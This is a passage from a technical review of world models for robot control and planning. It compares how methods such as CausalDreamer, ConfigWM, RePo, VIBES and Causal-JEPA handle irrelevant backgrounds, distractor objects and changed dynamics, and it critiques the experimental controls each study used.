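Sometimes an action and an outside force move the same object. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, study a version of Push-T in which gravity makes the block slide even when the agent does nothing. Dividing the scene into controllable and uncontrollable objects does not help here, because the block is both pushed and pulled. Their method divides the predicted change instead:

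predicted next state = world component + action component.

During training, an extra output estimates the world component. One loss term trains this estimate to stay the same when the researchers swap in a different action, but to differ between situations. Another penalises the two components for pointing in the same direction. After training, the planner uses the full prediction and does not need the extra output.

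Adding this training to LeWorldModel raised its success rate on the sliding task from 32% to 44%. Including frames in which the agent did nothing did not produce the same gain. The original model succeeded in 30% of trials when such frames made up 30% of its data. The improvement thus came from modelling an uncontrollable influence better, not from removing it.

The researchers then changed the direction and strength of gravity without retraining the models. The version with separate components still succeeded in 44% of trials, while plain LeWorldModel fell two points to 30%. The advantage carried over to the new gravity, but the change barely affected either model, so the test gives little evidence that separating the components protects against distribution shift.

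### CausalDreamer: four groups on top of a frozen tokenizer

CausalDreamer applies both distinctions to a pretrained model with 350 million parameters, which learned from recordings of 200 tasks. The model's tokenizer is a network that compresses each video frame into 4,096 numbers, from which a decoder can reconstruct the frame. The tokenizer learned without actions or rewards, so nothing in its training separated the robot from the background.

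Jha and colleagues leave the tokenizer frozen and re-encode its output:

1. Four small networks each read all 4,096 numbers and output a group of 1,024. The groups correspond to the four combinations of controllability and reward relevance.
2. The two networks for controllable groups also receive the previous action.
3. A decoder reconstructs the tokenizer's numbers from all four groups, while a reward predictor reads only the two reward-relevant groups. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times the reward error.
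4. With these parts frozen, the researchers fine-tune the pretrained dynamics model to predict the four groups instead of the tokenizer's original numbers.

The losses encourage the intended split only weakly. The reward-prediction loss encourages the reward-relevant groups to encode information useful for predicting reward, but nothing prevents the other groups from encoding it too. The controllable groups receive the action, but no loss requires them to represent its effects. The "uncontrollable" networks also receive the whole frame, so they could encode the position of the robot's arm.

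Jha and colleagues tested both models on ten familiar tasks, six altered versions of those tasks and four new environments. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches an expert. On the familiar tasks, CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 and the pretrained model 0.175. The table compares the altered versions with their originals.

| Change | Task | Pretrained, original | Pretrained, altered | CausalDreamer, original | CausalDreamer, altered |
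|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Catching a ball in a cup | 0.120 | 0.088 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| Background | Turning an object with a finger | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.316 |
| Object | Pushing a cube (altered: a banana) | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Maze | OGBench bottleneck | 0.447 | 0.260 | 0.494 | 0.240 |
| Maze | OGBench maze | 0.524 | 0.388 | 0.398 | 0.363 |
| Maze | Pygame maze | 0.568 | 0.647 | 0.569 | 0.527 |

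CausalDreamer scored higher than the pretrained model with both new backgrounds and the new object, but lower in all three new mazes. A new maze changes where the agent can go, so ignoring irrelevant scenery offers little help. In the four new environments, neither model's plans did meaningfully better than random actions. The pretrained model averaged 0.028 and CausalDreamer −0.055.

The new backgrounds did little harm to the pretrained model, whose score fell by 0.032 in one task and rose by 0.020 in the other. CausalDreamer was already ahead by 0.052 and 0.170 in the original scenes, and its lead grew to 0.087 and 0.229 with the new backgrounds. Most of that lead therefore reflects better performance in general, and only the growth could reflect greater robustness. Each score is an average over 20 episodes, and Jha and colleagues did no significance tests.

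The CausalDreamer study included a matched control, which received the same amount of fine-tuning on the tokenizer's original numbers. The control averaged 0.167 on the familiar tasks, across half as many episodes, so extra fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain CausalDreamer's higher average. But the study reports no results for the control on the altered tasks, which test robustness. The control also lacked the reward signal that shaped CausalDreamer's re-encoding. Training a single undivided group to predict rewards would show whether the gain comes from that signal or from the four-way split.

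To find where the latent state encodes the background, Jha and colleagues replayed the same actions from the same starting states with the old and new backgrounds. The two reward-irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the resulting change in the latent state in one task and 74% in the other, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding half of the tokenizer's original output. The re-encoding therefore moved much of the background information out of the reward-relevant groups, though about a quarter of the change remained there.

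The planner does not use this separation directly. It ranks plans by the rewards that the fine-tuned dynamics model predicts, and that model's reward head takes all four groups as input. The dynamics model also allows the action to affect every group. Background information can therefore still influence the plan, even if it is in a group labelled irrelevant. Jha and colleagues suggest that future work restrict which groups the reward head uses and which groups the action can affect, which would test the hypothesis more directly.

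### ConfigWM: when the instruction decides what matters

In most of these tests, the distractors look or move differently from the objects in the task. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, consider a harder case. Their Push-T scene contains up to nine T-shaped blocks of different colours, all moving as real pushed blocks do. All the blocks count as causal variables, so only the task determines which one matters.

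Their model, ConfigWM, takes a short text such as "gray T block" along with each image. The training works as follows:

1. The researchers cut moving objects out of other recordings, recolour them and paste them into a clean recording. This gives pairs of crowded and clean images.
2. An encoder receives the crowded image and the text. It learns to predict the features that the pretrained vision network DINOv2 extracts from a clean image containing the named object and the rest of the task.
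3. With the encoder frozen, a predictor like LeWorldModel's learns how the resulting latent state responds to actions.

A comparison model, DINOv2-WM, has the same predictor and planner but uses ordinary DINOv2 features and no text. The table gives success rates in per cent. Training included eight distractors for the middle column of results, while the predictor for the last column was trained only on scenes without distractors.

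| Task | Model | No distractors | Eight, as in training | Eight, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | LeWorldModel | 100.0 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Two-Room | DINOv2-WM | 98.0 | 52.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-Room | ConfigWM | 97.3 | 94.0 | 96.7 |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 81.3 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Push-T | DINOv2-WM | 58.7 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Push-T | ConfigWM | 49.3 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | 80.7 | 52.7 | 44.7 |
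| Cube | DINOv2-WM | 81.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Cube | ConfigWM | 83.3 | 68.0 | 68.7 |

ConfigWM's success rate fell much less than the other models' when distractors appeared, although on clean Push-T it was 32 points below LeWorldModel's. Training with distractors did not always help the other models. With one extra block on Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 4% of trials after training on such scenes and in 22% after training only on clean ones.

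The last column is not a fair test of unseen distractors, because ConfigWM's encoder was trained on crowded scenes at every level of difficulty. Only its predictor was not trained on these scenes, whereas no part of LeWorldModel was. DINOv2-WM is an incomplete control because it lacks both the text and the training on paired images, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues kept the model and the scenes the same but changed the text at planning time to name one of the other objects. Average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% that random actions achieve. The planner therefore depends on the encoder selecting the right object.

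Controllability could in principle have identified that object without text, since the pasted objects move regardless of what the agent does. The experiments did not compare against SMWM or CF-JEPA, so they do not show how well this would work. Controllability would not be enough if the robot could push either of two blocks but the task involved only one. The model would then need a reward, a goal or an instruction to identify the relevant block.

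ConfigWM gets this information from 57 million external training examples that specify what the clean scene should look like. To reduce the manual work for real images, Shen and colleagues had a vision-language model propose irrelevant objects and an image editor insert them into photographs. After encoders were trained on pairs of original and edited photographs, probes were worse at locating the inserted objects (average precision fell by 17.9 percentage points) but almost as good as before at locating the task objects. This experiment measured only the image features, without a world model or planner.

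## Experiments that group states by behaviour or limit what the state stores

CF-JEPA and CausalDreamer divide the latent state into parts. Other methods keep a single state and restrict what it stores. Some train the encoder to give two images the same code if they have the same consequences, while others limit how much information the state can take from each image.

### When two situations count as the same

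Bisimulation is the standard definition of when two states have the same consequences. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on block MDPs uses this equivalence.

Learned estimates of rewards and probabilities never match exactly, so most methods use a distance instead of a yes-or-no test. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give the version that many of them approximate, the on-policy bisimulation metric. For a fixed policy, it is

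d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(P(s), P(s′)).

Here r(s) is the expected reward under the policy, P(s) is the distribution of the next state and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, measured by d, between the possible next states of s and those of s′ when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. Because d appears on both sides of the equation, its value depends on the whole future.

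Suppose two images show a block in the same place, one on a white table and the other on a red one, and the policy ignores colour. The expected rewards are equal, so the first term is zero. After a push, the block's possible positions are the same in both and each table keeps its colour, so the paired next states also differ only in table colour. If D is the largest distance between any two such states, the equation gives D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

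In one state a block is one push from the goal, and in another it is two pushes away. The reward is 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A push in the first state earns 1 and moves the block to the goal, where it stays. A push in the second earns 0 and leaves the block one push away. The rewards differ by 1 and the resulting states are at distance 1, so the distance between the first two states is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

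Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a model-free agent, trains its encoder φ to reproduce these distances:

1. Draw two recorded situations and encode them.
2. Use a learned dynamics model to predict the distribution of the next code for each.
3. Add the difference in rewards to γ times the distance between the two predicted distributions.
4. Adjust the encoder so that ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ moves towards this sum.

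### Relevance to reward and causation

The exact definition of bisimulation has a causal element, because it compares what happens when the agent takes the same action in two states. In the coarsest grouping that satisfies the definition, a feature separates two states only if it affects some present or future reward. The grouping therefore ignores parts of the causal system that don't affect reward, such as a television in the background, even though each frame of its video is a cause of the next.

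Learning a metric can't separate a cause from a feature that always accompanies it in the data. In the robot's two recording sessions, table colour always matched block size, so an encoder that stores colour can reproduce the same distances between the recorded situations as one that stores size. The loss can favour size over colour only if the data also include large blocks on pale tables or small blocks on dark ones.

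### RePo's limit on new information

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, limit the information in the latent state directly. RePo is a Dreamer-style world model without an image decoder. It forms two distributions for the next latent state: q, which uses only the previous state and action, and p, which also uses the new image. Training makes the state as informative as possible about rewards, subject to

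KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε,

where the KL divergence measures how much the image added to the prediction. Storing a random video uses up this allowance at every frame without improving the reward predictions. A robot's leg costs less to store, because the action helps to predict where it will go. A fixed background adds new information only when it first appears, so the limit puts much less pressure on the model to discard it.

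In six control tasks with greyscale videos behind the robot, RePo learned faster and reached higher returns than Dreamer, TIA, the Denoised MDP and DBC, among others. The researchers also trained a small wheeled robot in a furnished room with two televisions playing random videos along its route. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and Dreamer reached it in none, but each method had only two training runs.

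In a test closer to the problem of spurious features, the researchers added a scoreboard showing the reward earned so far in the episode. This score depends on past rewards but doesn't affect later ones. RePo's average return was 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it. Images decoded from its latent state showed the robot's joints but not the score. But the scoreboard stayed accurate throughout, so the experiment did not test what happens when a correlation no longer holds.

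### From familiar distractors to unseen backgrounds

In those experiments, RePo was trained and tested with the same kind of distractor. To test a larger shift, Zhu and colleagues trained it on three control tasks with plain, static backgrounds and then put videos behind the robot. They concluded that the encoder was resilient to variations present in training but not invariant under a large shift.

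Their remedy updates only the image encoder and leaves the dynamics model and policy unchanged. It combines two training signals:

- The new encodings must fall within the range of the old ones. They need not have the same distribution, because an agent that misreads its surroundings at first visits only some of the familiar situations.
- Ten pairs of trajectories show the same situations with the old and new backgrounds, and the two images in each pair must receive the same encoding.

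RePo nearly recovered its original performance within 50,000 steps, without using rewards from the new environment. Neither signal was sufficient on its own. The recovery suggests that the old dynamics and policy still worked and that the main problem was the encoder (the encoder gap in the theory). Paired images are easy to produce in a simulator, but a real robot would have to repeat the same movements in both settings.

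Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared familiar and unseen backgrounds more systematically. They tested five metric-learning methods and two baselines, all model-free, on 14 image-based tasks. Greyscale videos, the usual distractor in this literature, were little harder than a plain background for the baselines. Switching to unseen greyscale videos reduced reward only slightly, even for soft actor-critic, which has no metric loss. Unseen colour videos were considerably harder. When agents trained with one fixed photograph as the background were tested on another, every method performed poorly.

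The researchers attribute this to variation during training, which a video provides and a fixed photograph does not. An agent that has seen only one background has no evidence that backgrounds are irrelevant. Success with unseen videos may therefore come more from the variety of the training images than from the metric.

To isolate the metric, Luo and colleagues trained a separate encoder on data from a standard agent and measured

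denoising factor = (N − P) / (N + P).

P is the average distance between encodings of the same task state with different noise, and N is the average distance between encodings of randomly chosen observations. An encoder that removes all the noise scores 1. In six tasks with noisy state variables instead of images, the metric loss removed some noise, but less than a loss for predicting the next latent state did. Adding the metric loss to the prediction loss generally gave no further improvement.

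### JEPA-Bisim under changed backgrounds

*JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) adds a small bisimulation encoder to DINO-WM, a world model that plans with frozen DINOv2 features. The encoder compresses the 384 numbers for each image patch to 32, and the model predicts and plans with the compressed features.

The tests used PointMaze, in which a ball has to roll to a target, and Push-T. The PointMaze tests also included a version of DINO-WM trained with domain randomisation, which varies the appearance of the training scenes at random. For this version, 40% of the training data had new background colours or gradients. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the relative loss from each model's original score in brackets. A negative loss is an improvement.

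| Background | PointMaze, DINO-WM | PointMaze, randomised DINO-WM | PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | Push-T, DINO-WM | Push-T, JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 82 | 78 | 48 | 36 |
| Slight change | 72 (10.0) | 82 (0.0) | 80 (−2.6) | 38 (21) | 36 (0) |
| Colour gradient | 60 (25.0) | 82 (0.0) | 76 (2.6) | 38 (21) | 36 (0) |
| Large colour change | 56 (30.0) | 68 (17.1) | 86 (−10.3) | 14 (71) | 32 (11) |
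| Large colour gradient | 48 (40.0) | 64 (22.0) | 78 (0.0) | 24 (50) | 32 (11) |
| Moving dots | 78 (2.5) | 82 (0.0) | 82 (−5.1) | 12 (75) | 30 (17) |
| Average of the five changes | 63 (21.5) | 76 (7.8) | 80 (−3.1) | 25 (47.6) | 33 (7.8) |

On PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim's average success under the five changes was about 18 percentage points above DINO-WM's, but only 5 points above the randomised version's. With 50 trials per condition, chance could explain the smaller gap. The randomised model did as well or better with the slight change, the mild gradient and the moving dots. JEPA-Bisim's advantage over it came entirely from the two large changes, and Toso and colleagues note that the large gradient lay outside the range of the randomised training images. Training on a wider range might have removed much of the difference.

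The Push-T experiment did not include a comparison with domain randomisation. JEPA-Bisim and DINO-WM each learned from only 1,000 samples, and JEPA-Bisim did worse on the original background. Its advantage therefore looks larger when measured by relative loss than by the difference in success rates, which averaged 8 points. DINO-WM was still slightly ahead under the two mild changes.

### Whether the loss can recognise an irrelevant background

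JEPA-Bisim trained only on the original PointMaze background, so its loss never compared two different ones. The loss also omits rewards. For two recorded situations with codes w and w′ and actions a and a′, it is

(‖w − w′‖ − γ · ‖T(w, a) − T(w′, a′)‖)²,

where T predicts the next code. Toso and colleagues argue that similar transitions are enough to identify equivalent states, and that a reward term would tie the model to one task.

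But without rewards, the exact metric has no content. Its equation becomes d = γW, and the argument that gave a distance of zero between the white and red tables now applies to every pair of states. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove a general bound that gives the same result:

largest distance ≤ c_R / (1 − c_T) × largest difference in expected reward,

where c_R and c_T are the weights on the reward and transition terms. Removing the reward term sets c_R to zero. A perfect solution would therefore give every position in the maze the same code.

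The loss also discourages the encoder from representing the effects of actions. If two recordings start in the same state but continue with different sampled actions, w equals w′, so the loss is lowest when both actions lead to the same next code. The ordinary prediction loss may counteract this.

An extra term prevents collapse by requiring the codes to vary, and its design strongly affects what the state retains. Toso and colleagues first used a standard version, which requires variation along every coordinate. After 50 rounds of training, they encoded three maze states on three backgrounds, and the codes for the same state were still separated by background. They then exempted the direction of greatest variation from this requirement, because in the pretrained features it mostly represented background and layout. After another 40 rounds, the codes for the same state were closer together.

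The bisimulation loss had thus not removed the background by itself in the first 50 rounds. The researchers' knowledge of the pretrained features probably helped, and the longer training may have too. The features themselves also mattered. When the researchers trained the vision network from scratch, success fell from 68% on the original background to 26% with the large colour change, and the average relative loss was 29.4%, worse than DINO-WM's. With two other pretrained networks, the average relative losses were 3.0% and 0.0%.

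The planning tests lack a matched control with the same compression and variance term but no bisimulation loss, so JEPA-Bisim's results show that the combination can work, but not that the bisimulation loss is responsible.

### The variational bisimulation study

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, presented VIBES, a Dreamer-style model that keeps the reward signal and does not estimate distances. During training, two networks predict the next latent state. The dynamics model receives the current latent state and the action, while an adversary also receives all the earlier images and actions. The training objective, which the model maximises, is

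log(dynamics model's probability ÷ adversary's probability) + log(probability of the reward).

If the encoder drops information that helps predict the next latent state, the adversary predicts better and the objective falls. Freed and colleagues prove that the best solution groups histories by bisimulation if the latent state can hold everything needed for both predictions and the data cover all histories and actions. Their encoder can't meet the first condition exactly because it adds a fixed amount of noise to its output.

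A state that stored every image could score perfectly on the objective, because treating every history as different also satisfies the definition of bisimulation. The encoder's noise is what pushes the model to discard distractors, by limiting how much information the 50-number latent state can carry.

The main test used six control tasks with background videos, a moving camera and changing robot colours. The models trained with four videos, and the researchers tested VIBES and its variants on four others. The table gives average returns after 500,000 steps, with 95% confidence intervals. HRSSM is a world model that combines image masking with a bisimulation loss.

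| Model | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| VIBES architecture with image reconstruction | 417 ± 49 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The version with image reconstruction is a close control because it keeps the rest of the VIBES architecture. VIBES beat it by 284 points, or by 189 without the adversary. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing reconstruction with predicting rewards and latent states under a capacity limit. The control also scored 140 points more than DreamerV3, so architecture mattered as well.

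The agents had already trained with video backgrounds and were evaluated on new videos, so this shift is milder than RePo's move from plain backgrounds to videos. The study reports no scores on the training videos, so the size of any drop is unknown.

A second experiment drew its backgrounds from the same 88 indoor scenes in training and evaluation. A robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap. VIBES scored 562 on the cube task and 757 on the tap task, while DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. The differences were not statistically significant, although DreamerV3 had three times as many parameters and trained on about twice as much experience.

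Freed and colleagues also checked how often an image's nearest neighbours in the latent space came from the same scene. On the cube task, the rate was 8.0% for VIBES and 40.9% for DreamerV3. A state unrelated to the background would give about 1.1%. DreamerV3 thus represented the background much more strongly, yet it performed at least as well as VIBES. With familiar scenes, a spurious feature in the latent state need not harm control. The experiment did not test whether DreamerV3's performance would drop more in new rooms.

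### When different states receive the same code

**Collapse.** Early in training, an agent may earn no reward. All expected rewards under its policy are then equal, so Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's bound implies that the on-policy distance between any two states is zero. An encoder that matches these distances loses the information the agent needs to find its first reward. In a version of CartPole that rewarded only a narrow range of pole angles, DBC struggled while soft actor-critic solved the task.

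Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong limited the size of the codes, which could otherwise also grow without bound. They added rewards for reaching unpredictable situations and trained the encoder to preserve information about the agent's actions. These changes helped in tasks with rare rewards and distractors, but most of the new information came from sources other than bisimulation.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces observed rewards with predicted ones and proves that the resulting distances between states do not all become zero, assuming that the reward predictor's errors vary. These distances may still not be useful, because errors that depend on the background could separate states that ought to share a code.

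**Dependence on the policy.** Suppose two drawers look almost the same but one is locked, and the agent that collected the data never pulled either. The on-policy metric can treat them as equivalent because it averages over the actions the policy takes. A planner that later evaluates pulling a drawer needs a state that distinguishes them.

Luo and colleagues note that the metric can also fail to ignore noise, even if the policy is optimal. For example, with γ = 0.9, taking a reward of 0.9 now is as good as waiting one step for a reward of 1. An optimal policy could take the immediate reward in front of a white wall and wait in front of a red one. The immediate rewards would then differ, so the metric would separate two states that are identical except for wall colour.

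If the original task depended only on a block's position, the encoder can discard its colour, and a planner can't later use that state to sort blocks by colour. Zhu and colleagues suggest training RePo to predict several rewards at once. Freed and colleagues say that VIBES has to relearn its representation when the reward changes. A state trained to reconstruct images stores more detail that the original task doesn't need, but the next task may need some of it.

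## Experiments with causal graphs and objects

Limiting what the latent state stores does not determine how the predictor uses it, so some world models also learn a causal graph that specifies which inputs each prediction may use. Others divide the scene into objects, because one object often affects another.

### A graph for three blocks

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, slide along a table. One spring connects A to B, another connects B to C, and the robot pushes only A. If each letter stands for a block's position and speed, three mechanisms describe the scene:

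- next A ← f_A(A, B, push)
- next B ← f_B(A, B, C)
- next C ← f_C(B, C)

An ordinary predictor uses all four inputs for all three predictions, which makes 12 links. The graph keeps only eight of them, which helps if the recordings contain a misleading pattern. Suppose the operator mostly pushed hard when C was already moving to the right. An ordinary predictor could use the push to predict C's speed, and a planner would then wrongly predict that a hard push moves C at once. The function f_C cannot make this mistake because the push is not one of its inputs. A push can still affect C, but only by moving A and then B.

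Now someone glues a weight to C. This makes f_C wrong but leaves f_A and f_B correct. Blocks A and B will also move differently, because the spring connects B to C, but they follow the same rules as before. The model therefore needs new data only to relearn f_C. An undivided network has no separate function for each block, so training it to correct its predictions for C can worsen its predictions for A and B.

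The assumption that most natural changes affect only a few mechanisms is called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, and it does not always hold. A stiffer spring between B and C changes two of the three mechanisms, and tilting the table changes all of them. The approach also requires a latent state that represents the blocks separately. FOCUS could start from measured variables, but a model that learns from images has to find the variables and the graph together.

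### Visual environments with known graphs

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built simple environments in which the experimenter knows the causal graph. In the physics environment, blocks of different weights stand on a grid, and a heavier block can push a lighter one. In one version, darker blocks are heavier and shape is irrelevant. In another, both colour and shape indicate which blocks are heavier. In the chemistry environment, changing one object's colour can change the colours of the objects it influences.

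The researchers compared three main kinds of world model. An autoencoder compresses the whole scene into one state. A graph neural network has a separate state for each object and computes interactions between pairs of objects. A modular model also separates the objects but has a different prediction network for each one.

A prediction counted as correct if the predicted latent state was closer to the true next state than to any other state in a large collection. In the planning test, the target was an arrangement produced by ten random moves, and the planner chose each move by its predicted immediate reward. The table gives both results as percentages for models trained with a contrastive loss.

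| Physics scene | Autoencoder, prediction | Autoencoder, success | Graph network, prediction | Graph network, success | Modular, prediction | Modular, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, shade shows weight | 34 | 2 | 72 | 66 | 91 | 7 |
| 5 blocks, shade shows weight | 45 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 52 | 1 |
| 3 blocks, colour and shape show weight | 44 | 36 | 28 | 19 | 66 | 70 |
| 5 blocks, colour and shape show weight | 72 | 3 | 89 | 68 | 93 | 63 |

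Separating the objects often helped a lot. With five blocks and both clues, the two structured models reached their targets in more than 60% of trials, compared with 3% for the autoencoder. But neither structured model was consistently better, and their results varied widely between training runs. For example, the modular model's 70% success rate has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points.

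The training loss mattered as much as the model's structure. When Ke and colleagues trained the modular model to reconstruct images instead, its success rate in the last scene fell from 63% to 3%.

Good prediction did not guarantee good planning. In the first scene, the modular model predicted better than the graph network but succeeded in only 7% of trials, compared with 66% for the graph network. In the second, the modular model identified the correct state one step ahead 99.7% of the time but reached only 28% of the targets one move away, compared with 22% for random actions.

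Prediction scores can mislead, as they did in an early version of the chemistry environment. The models had nearly perfect prediction scores but planned poorly. The objects' positions differed between episodes, so a model could pick out the correct next state by matching positions and shapes, without learning which colours influenced which. When the researchers kept the positions the same across episodes, the prediction scores fell sharply.

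They also tested shift by introducing new shades in the scenes where a block's shade shows its weight, measuring only prediction. With three blocks, ten-step prediction accuracy fell from 91% to 46% for the modular model, from 72% to 45% for the graph network and from 34% to 19% for the autoencoder. The structured models stayed ahead, but each model lost between 38% and 49% of its original score. With five blocks, the structured models did not lose accuracy, while the autoencoder's fell from 45% to 35%.

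These results are stronger evidence for using separate object states than for using causal graphs. Both structured models could use every object to predict every other, so nothing forced them to leave out objects that had no influence.

### Relearning one mechanism

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2022), in *Variational Causal Dynamics*, presented an early world model that learns such a graph from images. Their model, VCD, gives each latent variable its own prediction network and learns which inputs that network may use. It trains on several environments at once and also learns which mechanisms differ in each. The training objective is roughly

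fit to the recordings − λ_G · (number of links) − λ_I · (number of changed mechanisms),

where λ_G and λ_I set the price of each link and each change. The model therefore reuses a mechanism across environments unless a separate version improves the fit enough to justify its cost.

The test scene contained four particles that attracted or repelled each other, with an outside force acting on one of them. VCD trained on 2,000 trajectories from the normal environment and 2,000 from each of five altered ones. The changes included a missing spring, a heavier particle and a particle that could not move along one axis. The comparison models used PlaNet's transition network, either as one model for all environments or as a separate model for each.

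Lei and colleagues then restricted a particle's movement in a way that none of the models had seen. When the inputs were mixtures of the true positions, VCD traced the change to one latent variable after a single new trajectory. It also predicted much more accurately than the comparison models when new data were scarce, both with these inputs and with images.

Training VCD to use few links also affected which variables it learned. With images, one of its latent variables came to represent a particle's horizontal position. A particle that bounces off a side wall reverses only its horizontal movement, so horizontal and vertical coordinates need fewer links than diagonal ones. Sparsity can therefore favour one latent code over another that fits the images equally well.

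VCD predicted movements, but the experiments included no rewards or planning. The method also assumes that a given state produces the same kind of image in every environment, so it does not cover changes such as a repainted table.

### When new variables appear

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, extend the idea to tasks that introduce new variables. Their method, CSR, is a Dreamer-style world model with a learned graph. For each new task it works as follows:

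1. Keep the old model and adjust only a small set of change factors, which describe how the images, dynamics or rewards differ from before.
2. If the prediction error is still higher than it was at the end of training on the original task, add latent variables and train the new parts.
3. Remove the variables that the graph marks as unnecessary, then adapt the policy if step 2 added any variables.

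The researchers tested the method on a sequence of CartPole tasks with images as input. The table shows scores out of 500. AdaRL is an earlier method that adapts to changed distributions but cannot add variables.

| Task | Dreamer | AdaRL | CSR | Steps of data CSR needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |
| Different cart mass and gravity | 398 | 468 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Friction added to the track | 312 | 410 | 500 | 4,000 |
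| More forces to choose from | 356 | 408 | 500 | 10,000 |

All three methods reached the maximum score on the original task, so CSR's later lead reflects better adaptation, unless the maximum hid an earlier advantage. CSR needed 4% to 20% as much data for each new task as for the original. But every model received data from the new tasks, so the experiment does not show how reliable CSR's plans are immediately after a shift.

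The CartPole comparison cannot isolate the effect of the graph, because CSR also has change factors and can grow. Yang and colleagues ran a closer control on five Atari games, changing the game mode and difficulty between tasks. CSR's rewards rose faster and higher with the graph than without it. The researchers attribute this to the removal of redundant variables.

However, CSR keeps any variable that affects the image, even one that affects neither the reward nor other variables, so irrelevant scenery such as a background colour can stay in the latent state. If that colour changes, CSR can represent the difference with a change factor for images, but it has to estimate that factor from new observations.

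### CausalVAE as an added layer

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, add a causal layer between the encoder and the predictor of an existing world model. They first train the original model, then freeze it and train the new layer, and finally retrain the predictor on a mixture of the old and new latent states. The layer learns a matrix A of links between d variables, with the penalty

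tr(exp(A ⊙ A)) − d.

Here A ⊙ A squares each entry of the matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The penalty is zero only if the causal graph has no cycles, meaning no chain of links leads from a variable back to itself.

The main test was counterfactual. The researchers took a recorded situation, changed one variable, such as a body's position or speed, and simulated what would have happened next. A model passed if it ranked the resulting image first among several candidates. The researchers tested eight models with and without the layer in four environments.

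Average accuracy across the eight models rose from 12.4% to 23.7% in a task with three bodies under gravity. It rose less in the other environments, from 25.0% to 28.3% in chemistry, from 45.3% to 48.2% with flat shapes and from 25.8% to 26.9% with cubes. The layer improved 21 of the 32 combinations of model and environment. It sometimes harmed ordinary prediction over longer periods, and one model's ten-step accuracy in the chemistry environment fell from 78% to 25%.

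An ablation suggests that the causal layer was not the main reason for the gain. In the gravity task, a graph network's counterfactual accuracy rose from 11.5% to 31.0% with the full method. When only the causal layer was bypassed, accuracy was 27.7%, so more than 80% of the gain remained. The layer made a larger difference to ordinary one-step prediction, where bypassing it lowered accuracy from 91% to 80%. The size of the counterfactual gain is also uncertain, because the same network with the layer has a counterfactual accuracy of only 15.0% in the main results.

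Ding and colleagues used the simulator's true state, when available, to train the layer. Their proof that the method finds the correct graph assumes that a small network can recover this true state exactly from the latent state. The simulator therefore supplies much of the information about which variables exist. The experiments measured prediction in altered situations. They did not test altered appearances or planning.

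### Causal-JEPA: hiding whole objects

Object-based models usually represent a scene with slots, which are vectors that compete to account for different parts of the image. Ideally, each slot describes one object. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) distinguishes this from causal modelling because separating the state into objects does not show how an intervention on one object changes the others.

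In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) try to close that gap by hiding objects during training. The model receives several recent frames as slots. To hide an object, training removes all its slots except the earliest, which identifies it. The predictor must then reconstruct the missing history and forecast the future from the other objects and the robot's actions. In the scene with three blocks, hiding B would force the model to infer B's movement from A and C.

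The strongest result comes from CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of colliding objects. A separate network answered the questions from the world model's predicted trajectories. It answered 47.7% of the counterfactual questions correctly when no objects were hidden during training, 50.3% when two were hidden, and 68.8% when four were. The architecture stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of hiding objects. However, the videos did not introduce a distribution shift from the training scenes, and the task was to answer questions rather than to plan.

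On Push-T, the model planned about as well as DINO-WM and more than eight times as fast, using roughly 1% as many latent features. This test also used familiar scenes.

Masking block B only hides it from the predictor, so it is not an intervention in the usual sense. B still pulls on A and C, whereas removing it from the table would change how they move. Nam and colleagues state that "causal" in their title refers to predictive links from past to future that remain stable under masking, and that they do not claim to identify the true causes. *Do-JEPA* (2026) builds on the same slots and moves from masking to interventions, but it does not recover causal variables or a graph from pixels either.

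*Better Slots, Better Worlds* directly tests whether masking improves planning. On Push-T, the full Causal-JEPA recipe, which includes masking and direct readings of the robot's own position, succeeded in 85.3% of trials. Without either addition, a model with a better slot encoder succeeded in 84.7% and one with the original encoder in 74.7%. Masking helped the original encoder only when the model also received the position readings. Without those readings, masking made planning worse with either encoder.

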